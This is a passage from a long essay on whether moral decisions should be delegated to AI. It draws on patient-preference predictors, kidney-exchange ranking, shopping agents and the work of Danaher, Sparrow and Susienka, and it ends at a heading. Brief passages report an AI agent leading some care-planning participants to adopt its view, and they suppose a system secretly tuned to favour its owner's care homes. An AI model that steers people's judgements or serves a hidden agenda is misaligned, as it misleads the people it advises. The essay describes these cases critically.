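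The models also hardly ever chose to flip a coin, while people did so much more often. Further training on 3,960 human choices raised one model's accuracy at predicting such choices from 58% to 77%, though a simple decision tree did just as well. The training also taught models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. A model that agrees with people isn't necessarily right, but if two patients have equally strong claims, a coin gives each an equal chance, and a model that always prefers one denies the other that chance.

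### Small choices made by agents

Freedman and colleagues mention another reason to leave moral decisions to computers: each decision may be too small to bother a person with, although together they matter a great deal. They had online advertising in mind, but the same is true of the decisions AI agents make when they shop, book and write for a user.

Buying eggs is one of the standard examples in the literature on value-driven advisors. Until now, shoppers have chosen their own eggs, often without thinking about the hens, but an agent told to order the groceries chooses for them. Suppose it does this for a million households that each eat 300 eggs a year. A hen lays roughly that many in a year, so whether the agent usually buys the cheapest eggs or free-range ones affects the lives of about a million hens, far more than any single shopper's choice does.

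There is little direct evidence on how well agents handle such choices, and the closest comes from a much weightier task. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored AI agents in advance care planning, where people work out what treatment they would want if they became unable to speak. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, in about 12% of cases the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant came to accept its reasoning. These participants may have been persuaded by a better argument or just a fluent one. Choo, one of the researchers, warned that people may adopt a position that came from the model and mistake it for their own.

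Those participants could at least see that the agent disagreed with them. Someone whose agent buys her groceries may never learn that there was a choice. She could avoid this by telling the agent once that she cares about animal welfare and checking now and then what it buys. The agent would then be a value-driven advisor with permission to act, and she would have handed over the shopping but kept most of the moral decision.

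### When every option does wrong

The reasons given so far for delegating are that a machine might decide better or save people trouble. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) gives a different reason, which applies even when there is no better decision to find.

A tragic choice, in this sense, is a conflict between moral obligations that no decision can fully resolve. Suppose a doctor has time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She might calculate that saving the younger one adds more years of life, but she also had a duty to the older one, who dies. Danaher borrows an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that when moral obligations conflict, the one a person fails to meet doesn't disappear. He compared obligations to desires, and contrasted both with beliefs. A man who learns that he got married on a Saturday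 stops believing that it was a Friday. But if he wanted to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chose Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which requires ignoring the truth. They can decide and accept responsibility, which exposes them to guilt and often to unfair blame. Or they can pass the decision to someone else, as when two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field go to an arbitrator. But that moves the burden onto another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at a great deal of traumatic material so that its users don't have to. As far as anyone knows, present-day machines do not suffer from making hard decisions, so delegating to a machine removes the burden instead of moving it to someone else. Danaher limits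 the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and actually weigh the competing considerations. He also accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

The main reply is that whoever delegates stays responsible. Danaher illustrates Ezio Di Nucci's version with hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments. The managers would have been responsible if their own division had gone wrong, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher answers that the farmers can be blameless for going to the arbitrator even if the arbitrator divides the field badly. He adds that nobody should have blamed the managers for a truly tragic choice in the first place.

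That last answer also weakens the case for the machine. If the doctor does not deserve blame, people could stop blaming her without automating her decision. Her own guilt would remain, and arguments may not relieve it. A machine might spare her that guilt, but so might a lottery if the two patients' claims were equal. Danaher accepts lotteries for some cases but thinks machines are more useful when there are many considerations that are not evenly balanced.

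It is also unclear how much relief a machine would bring. A programmer may have to state exactly how much one good counts against another, which makes the conflict harder to ignore. Danaher replies that designers can build systems whose weighing remains obscure, much as it does in a human mind. But then it is hard to tell whether the system weighs the right things, which was one of his own requirements. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* also questions whether a personalised predictor would make things easier for surrogates. If a daughter wants treatment to continue and learns that the model predicts her mother would have refused it, she may feel worse than if she had never asked.

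### Which conditions favour delegation

Some decisions are better suited to delegation than others. Five features of a decision affect the earlier comparison of how much harm a machine's errors and people's errors can be expected to cause.

A known bias makes a person more likely to decide wrongly. It also makes advice less useful, because a biased person tends to dismiss the advice she most needs. This is why courts decide disputes rather than just advise the parties.

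Checkable results matter because nobody can rely on the comparison without some idea of how often the machine is wrong. Researchers cannot check predictions about patients who are unable to say what they want, so they have to test predictors on people who can and hope the results carry over.

Prior consent reduces the loss of freedom, though it doesn't change the error rates. Someone who agrees while healthy that a predictor may be used on his behalf has exercised his autonomy. Earp and colleagues discuss a further suggestion, that a predictor draft a person's advance directive for him to correct while he still can. He would then have checked the predictions as well as consented to them.

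Reversibility lowers the harm of each error, because someone can notice the mistake and undo it.

The main alternative to handing over a decision is for the AI to advise and a person to decide, but time pressure removes that option. A self-driving car about to crash can't consult its passengers, so the Moral Machine survey asked the public in advance whom such a car should spare. Doctors treating a severe brain injury have longer, but *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that tools for predicting patients' preferences will be useful there only if their designers account for how time-sensitive the decisions are.

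| Condition | Treating a patient who cannot speak | Breaking ties in a kidney exchange | Small choices by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known human bias | Relatives often misjudge the patient's wishes | Committees set weights ad hoc, but the bias is unclear | Shoppers often overlook the moral question |
| Checkable results | Only by testing on people who can answer | Experts can check the matching, but not whether the ranking is fair | Yes, if the agent keeps a record |
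| Prior consent | Possible, but most people leave no instructions | Patients could accept the rule when they join | The user can state her values in advance |
| Reversibility | Often none | None after a transplant, though the rule can change | Usually high |
| Time pressure | Severe in some emergencies | Complexity matters more than time | The number of choices matters more than time |

Anna's decision only partly meets these conditions. She has a stake in the outcome, because a care home would let her sleep. But her guilt about breaking faith with her father pushes her toward keeping him at home, so it is hard to say which way she is biased. She could check the result to some extent, since she would see whether he settled in, but she would never know how another year at home would have gone.

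Consent is a bigger problem because Anna can consent only for herself, and much of this decision concerns her father, who never agreed to let an AI decide. If she is his surrogate, the law entrusts the decision to her because of who she is, and she would be passing it on to an AI. Marchegiani would want her to examine direct evidence for herself, such as her father's statement that he never wanted to live in a home. A predictor might still help answer whether he would have said "never" if he had foreseen leaving the stove on and wandering out at night.

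Anna could make the move easier to reverse by starting with a two-week stay and keeping his room as it is. She has little time, but it is days rather than seconds, and a door alarm might add a few weeks. That gives her time to take advice before she decides.

The best candidates for delegation are therefore parts of her decision. An AI could find the available places, compare their costs, and estimate both the risk of an accident at home and what her father would want now. Prediction can't settle how much her own health should count against his wish, and neither can substituted judgement or a survey of the public. Danaher might reply that it would be kind to relieve her of exactly this kind of conflict. But she would still have to drive her father to the care home, and if he asked why he was there, she could hardly tell him that the system had decided.

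### Whether the limits would hold

Many people who would accept a predictor for unconscious patients worry that people would then hand over other decisions too. Danaher himself warns that people who delegate tragic choices too readily may end up delegating all their choices. One reason is convenience, since studies of automation have repeatedly found that people defer to machine recommendations to save effort.

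Institutions may also come to expect people to follow AI advice that was meant to be optional. Bioethics Today raises the possibility that if a personalised predictor worked as well as its designers hope, relatives and doctors might become morally or even legally obliged to follow it. Doctors would be fairly safe from blame if they followed an accurate predictor, but would have to justify themselves if they overrode it and turned out to be wrong. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on both the predictor and the kidney weights, told the journalist Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could consult the AI without following it blindly. That is how the designers intend it to be used, but a hospital's lawyers may want doctors to defer to it.

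One reply is that expansion isn't always a mistake. If a predictor proves reliable for decisions about resuscitation and meets the same conditions for decisions about surgery, there is good reason to use it for both. The objection is a good one when delegation spreads and nobody checks the conditions again. Danaher proposes asking openly, before delegating, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. This would work better if someone had to ask again every few years, since the people who approved the first use may have left by the time later ones are added.

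The law gives some reason for optimism, because courts have settled disputes for centuries without taking over people's friendships or choice of career. Their jurisdiction is defined, and people can object when a court exceeds it. Some machines have similar limits. The kidney algorithm can't sacrifice a transplant to save a more popular patient, because Freedman and colleagues made the maximum number of transplants a constraint, which can't be changed without rewriting the program. A general-purpose agent has no such limit unless its developer or user sets one, so a person who lets it choose which eggs to buy can also ask it what to do about her father.

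## The case for keeping a person as the one who decides

If Anna's father asked why he had to leave his home, she could hardly answer that the system had decided it. Some philosophers think this would be a bad answer even if the system had decided correctly, for two reasons. First, moral enhancement should make Anna a better judge, and she can become one only by making moral judgments herself. Second, the people a decision affects may have a claim to have it made by a human being who understands what is at stake for them.

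One of these reasons can apply without the other. A judge about to retire has little left to learn from passing sentence, but she may still owe the defendant a decision of her own. Someone wondering whether to give up eggs might learn a great deal from working it out, though it makes no difference to the hens whether a person or an AI does so.

### Better agents and better conduct

Lara and Deckers worry about moral disagreement, machine error and moral progress, but they would object to letting even a machine with perfect judgement decide for people. They value good conduct because it reflects a better agent, so they want AI to help people reason and let them reach their own conclusions. Lara goes further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), arguing that nobody can strengthen a person's morality without taking that person's autonomy seriously. He thinks the advocates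 of moral drugs and most advocates of moral AI have failed to do this.

Part of the case depends on how moral enhancement is defined. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives, so that they do what they ought to do for its own sake. Obeying a system to avoid a fine doesn't qualify, nor does simply following good advice. By that definition, a substitutive system cannot morally enhance anyone. But a defender of substitution can drop the word "enhancement" and ask why Anna's growth as a moral agent should matter more than her father's safety.

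One answer is that better agents also behave better in situations the AI doesn't cover. Landes and colleagues point out that someone who understands why it is wrong to steal from a friend can recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar case, while someone who has only learned that it is wrong may not. And if the AI stops working, a person who merely obeyed it is no better at deciding than she was before. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more available, and Anna carries hers in her pocket. The remaining argument is that being someone who sees what matters is better in itself. Many people would agree, but they might accept one extra wrong decision in a thousand for its sake and refuse one in ten, particularly if somebody else were harmed by the mistakes.

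### Machines that command and machines that inspire

If the aim is to make the user a better moral agent, it matters how an AI leads them to the right answer. Landes and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Sonja and Rahij are considering a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, or he can point at the window. Either way she learns that it is raining, but her knowledge depends on his reliability if she takes his word for it, and on her own eyesight if she looks.

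An "authority machine", in their terms, gives moral advice for the user to take at face value, while an "inspiration machine" helps her make up her own mind. The difference depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about, not on how the advice is worded. A question like "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, and a statement like "Eating the steak is right because it will give you the most pleasure" can make someone wonder whether pleasure is a good enough reason.

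An advantage of inspiration is that its source need not be reliable. Suppose Rahij has a running joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that the statistics are wrong. An AI could help in the same way without knowing anything about morality.

But Sonja would normally laugh at the joke and forget it, whereas she would check her work if a colleague with training in statistics asked the same question. So the machine has to seem competent enough for people to take it seriously, but not so competent that they stop thinking. Landes and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. It probably gets worse as AI improves, because it is usually sensible to believe a very reliable adviser.

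### An advisor that works from the user's values

The best-known value-driven design comes from Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The philosopher Roderick Firth had used an ideal observer to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, an act is right if such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer knows all non-moral facts and can hold them in mind at once. It has no personal stake, feels no passion that could distort its view, and judges consistently. In other respects it is like an ordinary person.

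No human being fits Firth's description of an ideal observer, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Their advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. It would have to select the relevant facts rather than take in all of them, so it would need a standard of what matters morally. Firth couldn't give his observer such a standard without assuming part of what he was trying to explain. Giubilini and Savulescu take the standard from the user, so the advice is always conditional on the user's own principles.

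The advisor would work like a restaurant app, which uses a map and prices to find places that meet the user's criteria. The advisor would add a moral criterion, such as avoiding meat from intensive farms. Few people could state all their principles this neatly, so it might ask them about a range of situations and infer the rules they seem to follow. It could rank the options instead of naming only the best, and it could consider the values of other people the choice affects. For Anna, it might rank a night carer first, a two-week trial stay second and a permanent move third.

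An AI advisor mainly helps people who know what they value but fail to act on it, like someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin go. It helps less if the person's values are the problem. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that the advice will sometimes be startling enough to make people think again. A utilitarian might learn that her principles require her to give most of her income to charity. She could settle on giving a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. She is looking for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which her principles and her particular judgements fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu also propose that experts build in moral filters so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, for example.

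Landes and colleagues still regard this advisor as an authority machine. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust a system that starts from their own, and they may feel that they finished their moral thinking when they set it up. Startling advice would counteract this only if users argued with it, and they might instead obey or ignore it.

The filters raise a different problem, which Volkman and Gabriels present as a dilemma for all such designs. If the advisor only makes people more consistent, it improves them very little. If its makers steer users towards particular moral views, users who don't share those views must either obey or stay wrong, and the design may turn into exhaustive enhancement. This seems too pessimistic for very basic filters, since a ban on recommending theft leaves Anna's question almost entirely open. The dilemma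 becomes serious when a filter settles the point she is unsure about, for instance if experts had decided that a patient's earlier wishes always outweigh his present safety.

### Socratic questions and rival mentors

Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant would start without a list of values. The user proposes an answer, the assistant tests it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would compare her factual claims with the evidence, ask what she means by her key terms and point out faulty steps in her argument. Suppose Anna justifies moving her father by the happiness of everyone involved, and a week later insists on keeping a promise to him regardless of how it affects anyone's happiness. The assistant would ask which principle takes priority. It would mention established positions in ethics and tell her when she departs sharply from common opinion, without requiring her to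 agree with either. It might also use sensors to detect that she has hardly slept and warn her that she is in no state to decide. Once she has decided, it would help her work out how to act on her decision.

Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program that worked somewhat like this. It presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a patient with severe burns who wanted doctors to stop his painful treatment. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time the program asked them whether his wish should prevail, then showed them information that might change their minds.

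Volkman and Gabriels find neutral questioning too bland. They note that the real Socrates had views of his own, and they doubt that an AI that only checks facts and logic can teach much practical wisdom. They propose giving people several AI mentors, each trained in one tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius. The mentors would argue with the user and perhaps with one another, but the user would stay in charge. A Confucian mentor might press Anna on what a daughter owes her father, and a Stoic might ask which parts of the outcome she can control.

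Volkman and Gabriels would judge the results as a teacher judges philosophy students, by how clearly, deeply and sensitively people take part in the discussion. In 2023 they thought existing technology might already be good enough. As evidence they cited a project that trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and produced text that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes combining several language models for a different purpose, to create an advisor in the ideal-observer tradition.

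It is hard to treat mentors as oracles when they contradict each other, which is an advantage over having a single advisor. But Anna has no quick way to choose between them. She might listen to the one who already agrees with her, as Sartre's young man could have done by choosing a priest who would give him the advice he wanted.

### Whose dilemma it is

All these designs leave the decision with the user so that she can improve. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives a reason that doesn't depend on her improving. He argues that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it.

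His main example is close to Anna's situation. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher but left no instructions, and Adam loves him. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

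Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, and contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a garage's advice about a noise in his engine. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. If the garage was wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a sensible choice, whereas any remorse Adam feels will be about his own decision. Anyone good enough at mathematics could do Brian's calculation for him, but Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, denies that anyone could make Adam's decision for him. Sparrow still thinks Adam could choose wrongly, because otherwise he would have no dilemma.

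The example is persuasive partly because Adam does so little. If he had asked the app for its reasons, argued with them at length and then followed its advice, he would no longer seem shallow, although he would have done the same thing. A person can also be responsible for a decision without relying on their own judgement. A ship's captain remains responsible for the ship when she follows the directions of a harbour pilot who knows the channel better, and she might be at fault if she ignored them.

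Sparrow can reply that steering is a practical matter. He accepts that others can settle the practical side of a decision, but holds that its moral side stays with the person. On this view, Anna could let the AI estimate the risk of another year at home, but not decide what she owes her father.

Sparrow also argues that a machine's moral advice has no authority. The most valuable advice about a dying parent tends to come from someone who has faced the same choice, and words that are profound when she says them would be banal printed on a tea towel. A machine hasn't lived a life that could give its words that authority, and it has no face or body to show that it means them.

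Nikolaj Møller, an ethicist, replies with counterexamples in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Readers often judge an author to be wise without seeing her face. Henry, a shy man with a stutter, may have no moral authority in his church and still be a superb judge of Christian ethics, so his family are right to follow his advice. Møller concludes that better judgement makes advice worth following. He seems right, but this doesn't show that Adam's decision could belong to anyone else. Møller himself says that people remain responsible for what they do, even if an AI told them to do it.

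### What a judge owes the defendant

Adam's father has more to lose than Adam does. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) asks what people like him can demand from those who decide about them. Susienka argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to an AI could degrade the people concerned, even if the AI always reached the same conclusion as human experts.

Susienka's argument starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, she thinks this respect requires a person to grasp what the sentence means for that particular life, endorse it and tell the defendant. She calls this bearing the moral weight. An official who just reads out an AI's conclusion doesn't do it. Susienka thinks the AI can't do it either, because it lacks self-awareness, emotions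 and the shared vulnerability from which compassion can grow.

The duty is clearest between people who already have a relationship. Doctors have duties to their patients, and judges to the defendants in their courtrooms. Citizens have duties to one another because they share responsibility for the laws and for how the state punishes. A judge or jury who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of them has reason to ask whether the law is just, and Susienka fears that citizens will stop asking if machines apply it for them. Her objection holds even when the machine has made no mistake and everyone knows whose job the decision was, so it is different from the worry that nobody would answer for a machine's mistakes.

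Susienka argues that an unbiased AI court would treat people alike without anyone recognising them as equals. She adds that a defendant deserves a judgement about her own case, while AI relies on statistics about other people.

Susienka's last claim, that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, is weaker. If nine out of ten patients in a certain condition never wake up, there is good reason to expect that a particular patient in that condition won't. Human judges generalise from earlier cases too. An AI that reads every page of the file may well know more about a defendant than a judge who has forty cases that day, but an AI court still has nobody who finds it hard to pass the sentence.

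Defendants may not value that very highly. If a judge made twice as many wrong decisions as the AI, many would prefer the AI. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and she would not stop people who have suffered from biased courts from choosing an AI judge. She defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, which the philosopher John Tasioulas has also supported. The right seems to belong to the person affected, so that person could waive it, but a court could not waive it on their behalf to save money. Susienka leaves the exact limits to public debate, but expects the right to cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships.

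Susienka doubts that giving a person the power to override the AI would be enough. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that people in this role might be reluctant to intervene and could become "moral crumple zones", whose main function is to absorb the blame. Susienka's own example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its makers did not intend anyone to rely on it alone, but she reports that people frequently have.

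If Anna owes her father a human decision, she may not have to reach it alone. She could read the AI's verdict, think it over, and then tell him that she has decided. That would meet most of Susienka's requirements if thinking it over made the view her own and didn't just delay her agreement.

### Whether assistance turns into substitution

Defenders of delegation can reply that an AI assistant always either leaves people to work out the answer or gives them one they would be unwise to reject. The first process is slow and may not produce an answer, and in the second the AI is effectively making the decision.

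Supporters of assistance concede much of this. Volkman and Gabriels admit that their approach may make moral improvement no easier than it is now, and that rival mentors could even make it harder. Lara and Deckers expect people to trust an AI assistant more than a human one and to find its reasoning much harder to resist. If they are right, Anna may have the final say but almost never disagree with the assistant.

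The earlier example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time shows how strong the pressure to agree can be. If their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, they are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The AI is right in 69% of the disagreements. Let q be the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly. Her overall accuracy is then:

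0.72 + 0.26q

| What she does when they disagree | Disagreements settled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always overrides the AI | 31% | 80% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 85% |
| Always yields to the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Checks the reasons and is right four times in five | 80% | 93% |

Suppose a person consults an AI that makes better moral decisions than she does. If she always overrides it when they disagree, she gains nothing by consulting it, and would do better to choose between the two answers by tossing a coin. If she always defers to it, she does as well as the AI, but her own judgement never affects the result.

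The assumption of independent errors is also fairly favorable to her. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share many human mistakes. If she got wrong every question that the AI got wrong, the two would disagree in only 10% of cases, and the AI would be right in all of those cases. These figures are only illustrative, and many moral questions have more than two possible answers. Richter notes in *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) that studies of how moral advisors influence people remain scarce, so there is little evidence about what happens in practice.

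Even a person who always defers to the AI may keep part of what the critics of substitution want to protect. If Anna has to form her own view before she sees the AI's, as the Socratic design requires, she still practises moral judgement and has to think about what the move would mean for her father. This takes time and never changes the outcome. Forming her own view may be worth a few days in Anna's case, but a doctor with a full ward would find the time harder to justify.

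To do better than the AI and still be the one who decides, Anna needs a way to tell when she should overrule it. Reasons she can check would help, because it is often easier to recognise a good reason than to think of one. If the AI points out that her father has only ever left the house between two and four in the morning, she can check this in her diary and see why a night carer might be enough. She is then in Sonja's position at the window, and the AI's general reliability hardly matters.

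This works less well for the moral part of the question. She can't learn from a diary how much an old wish counts against a present danger, and an argument about it can be convincing without being right. She also has to do the checking. In the experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with none, so people may not give reasons much attention.

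It would also help to know where Anna and the AI are each weak. Suppose half the questions depend mainly on records and risks, and on these the AI is right 98% of the time and Anna 70%. The other half depend on knowing the people involved, and on these the AI is right 82% of the time and Anna 90%. On average the AI is still right 90% of the time and Anna 80%. But if she defers to the AI on records and risks and relies on herself for the rest, she will be right 94% of the time. She will also have decided half the questions herself and have a good reason for deferring on the others. However, to divide the questions this way, she has to know which kinds of moral question the AI tends to get wrong, and nobody can give her a list of correct answers to check it against.

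## Whether an AI can judge better than a person, and how anyone could tell

In medicine, researchers can often check a diagnosis against the correct answer. If a patient's strange fever turns out to be a rare infection, they can go back and see who recognised it. But nobody can look up how much Anna's father's old wish should have counted. It is therefore much easier to show that an AI handles some parts of a decision well than that it makes better moral decisions.

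An AI could judge better than a person because it knows more of the facts, such as how likely Anna's father is to hurt himself at home. It could also apply a given standard more consistently, so that two families in the same position get the same answer. Or it could have a better standard, one that gives the right weight to an old wish that has become dangerous to honor. An AI could know everything about dementia and treat every family alike, and still give old wishes far too much weight.

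### Knowing the facts

The best evidence on whether an AI can judge facts better than a person comes from medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system and physicians worked through the same simulated cases. The system has to find out the symptoms and test results itself, whereas most medical AI receives them all at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

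EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The size of the AI's lead depended on how much help the physicians had. Access to references cut the lead from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold, and the physicians still worked alone, without specialists to consult. The cases were also simulated, so the scores don't show that real patients would do better with the AI.

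Much of the accuracy seems to come from general-purpose models of the kind Anna might consult. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 scored 78.6% without the simulated panel, at an estimated cost per case of $7,850 in tests and consultations. The panel scored 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for slightly less than $7,850.

Skill at establishing facts matters morally because many dilemmas depend on facts. If Anna's father has started wandering at night because of an infection or a new drug, treatment might stop it, and she would no longer have to choose between his wish and his safety. But if the wandering continues, she still has to make that choice, even with a perfect diagnosis.

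### Applying a standard consistently

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* divides moral reasoning into two steps and tests language models on both. The first step is to derive an instruction for a particular situation from an abstract value. In one case, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value is sanctity, and the instruction is to uphold the sanctity of life. The second step is to check whether an action, such as helping the patient die, fits the instruction.

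The researchers used OpenAI models to generate cases and arguments, including plausible arguments for the wrong side, and people with at least graduate-level education graded the arguments. Language models then tried to reproduce the grades. The best model agreed with the human graders about 71% of the time on whether an argument had applied an instruction correctly, a yes-or-no question. It agreed with them 42% of the time on how convincingly an argument had derived the instruction, a question with five possible answers.

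The models also wrote their own arguments. The best scores were 98% for applying an instruction and 80% for deriving one. But a small AI classifier marked the arguments, and it had agreed with the human graders in only 75% of cases on a separate test, so the 98% score is hard to interpret.

The study left out reasoning models and used open models from 2024 and early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well today's best systems would do. But the difficulty it identified is real. "Respect your father's wishes" might mean that Anna should keep her promise, do what he would want if he understood his condition, or ask him again on a good morning. Choosing between these interpretations is much harder than checking whether a care home fits the one she has chosen.

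Consistency also means giving the same answer when only the wording changes. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, cited in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and that most of them leaned towards answering "no". A model with that second bias might answer "no" both when Anna asks whether she should move her father and when she asks whether she should keep him at home. Another work cited in the 2026 paper found that models' ethical reasoning depends on the language in which a question is asked.

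*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) compared people's answers to moral scenarios with those of language models. Both tended to reject harming someone for the greater good, but the models were more sensitive to whether the scenario was framed personally. This sensitivity is a fault only if the framing should make no difference, and people disagree about whether it should.

Contradictions reveal errors even when no one knows the right answers. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions in two equivalent wordings and contradicts itself on 10% of the questions. One answer in each contradiction must be wrong, so at least 5% of all its answers are wrong. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a related test called transitivity. A judge who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience. Researchers can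 give the same tests to people, who would no doubt fail some of them too.

A judge can pass every test of consistency and still be wrong every time. The two DeepSeek models that always gave the kidney to the younger patient were perfectly consistent, but that doesn't show they were right to favor the younger patient.

### Why high ratings do not show that an answer is right

Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check an AI against, so researchers often ask readers which answers seem better. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) summarises the best-known comparison, by Dillion and colleagues (2025). Participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than both that of a representative sample of Americans and that of an expert ethicist who writes an advice column for the *New York Times*.

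Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had already found something similar with the older GPT-4. Readers who did not know who had written each moral evaluation rated the AI's as better than people's on almost every measure. They could usually pick out the AI's evaluations when asked, possibly because those seemed better.

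The 230 participants in the study by Garcia and colleagues also preferred the models' assessments overall, but agreed less with those they believed a machine had written. This looks like prejudice against machines, though participants may have guessed "machine" whenever they disliked an answer.

These results show that AI answers impress people, but they can't show that an AI has a better moral standard than its readers. An AI with a better standard would disagree with readers on the questions they get wrong, and they would mark it down. An AI that shared their mistakes and wrote well would get higher ratings. In a slaveholding town in 1850, for example, most readers would probably have given the highest ratings to an eloquent defence of slavery.

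Asking readers to rate "correctness" doesn't avoid this problem, because the rating is still their opinion. Beating an expert ethicist doesn't avoid it either, because ethicists disagree with one another. Substitution requires an AI that is right where people are wrong, which is where their ratings are least reliable. Ratings are more useful for detecting answers that almost everyone would find monstrous or confused.

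*MoReBench* (2025) relies on experts with a doctorate in moral philosophy or equivalent experience, and focuses more on a model's reasoning than on its verdict. Part of it tests reasoning within five moral theories. For each theory, it uses ten scenarios in which someone asks for advice, ten in which an AI has to act by itself, and ten that experts wrote, for a total of 150. A model that reasoned well within all five would show that it can apply any of them, but it would still need a way to decide about Anna's father when the theories disagreed.

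### No agreed standard to build in

Lara and Deckers consider this disagreement a serious obstacle to letting a machine decide, because it is unclear which moral theory the machine should follow. Developers could offer a utilitarian system and a Kantian one and let users choose, but Lara and Deckers reply that this would make things worse. Suppose Anna's system tells her to move her father, and her brother's tells him that they must keep their promise. If both of them have stopped judging for themselves, they have no way to reach agreement.

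Another option is to ask the public. The Moral Machine survey, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked over two million people from more than 200 countries and territories whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. The answers varied between cultures. In a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, people had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old.

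The survey shows that people disagree, but not who is right, and even complete agreement wouldn't settle that. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, points out that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender, and that most people today accept horrific treatment of animals. A machine that satisfied those preferences would be doing wrong on a large scale.

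Language models weaken the practical side of the objection. Developers don't have to choose a moral theory before building a model, because it learns from writing by people of every persuasion and can argue from most points of view. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* goes further and proposes that the assistant work with whatever values "the relevant moral authorities" supply, but someone then has to decide who those authorities are.

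The moral side of the objection still holds. Any verdict an AI reaches about Anna's father gives some weight to his old wish, and training produces that weight whether or not anyone chose it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* cites earlier research which found that most language models lean towards Western moral principles. Such a bias is harder to see than a theory a programmer has written down.

People don't agree on a moral theory either, and Anna's own standard is as open to dispute as a machine's, so the lack of agreement doesn't show that she would judge better. The disagreement matters more for the machine because its standard would apply to every family that used it, not just one. But the main theories agree on many questions. Utilitarians, Kantians and Confucians would all condemn a care home that tied residents to their beds to save on staff, so a machine could do a lot of good without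 settling their disagreements.

A related danger is a hidden agenda. Lara and Deckers fear that designers would build in their own interests, and Berber has a similar concern. Suppose the company behind Anna's system owns care homes and adjusts the system to recommend a home in 55% of close cases instead of 50%. No family would notice, since each recommendation would look reasonable. An auditor with a thousand such cases probably would, because the system would recommend a home about 550 times instead of 500, and chance alone would rarely shift the total by more than about 30.

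The auditor could also submit the same case twice, changing only who owned the home with a free bed. Both checks need access to the system and its records. A company with something to hide has a reason to refuse that access, so any law that let AI make such decisions should probably require it to be given.

### Faults that nobody programmed

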